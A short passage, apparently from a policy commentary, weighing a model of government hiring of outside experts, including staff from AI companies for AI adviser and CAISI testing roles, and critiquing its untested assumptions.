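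As an example of outside expertise, they describe how Obama turned to technologists from industry when healthcare.gov, the government's health insurance website, crashed on its first day in 2013. They didn't test their model on data, so it isn't evidence that this usually happens. They also assumed that the new official can't change what the government wants, which critics of hiring from OpenAI or Anthropic doubt. The assumption looks weak for a senior AI adviser, whose job is partly to advise the president on what goals to pursue, but more plausible for an engineer who tests AI models at CAISI and leaves the policy to others.
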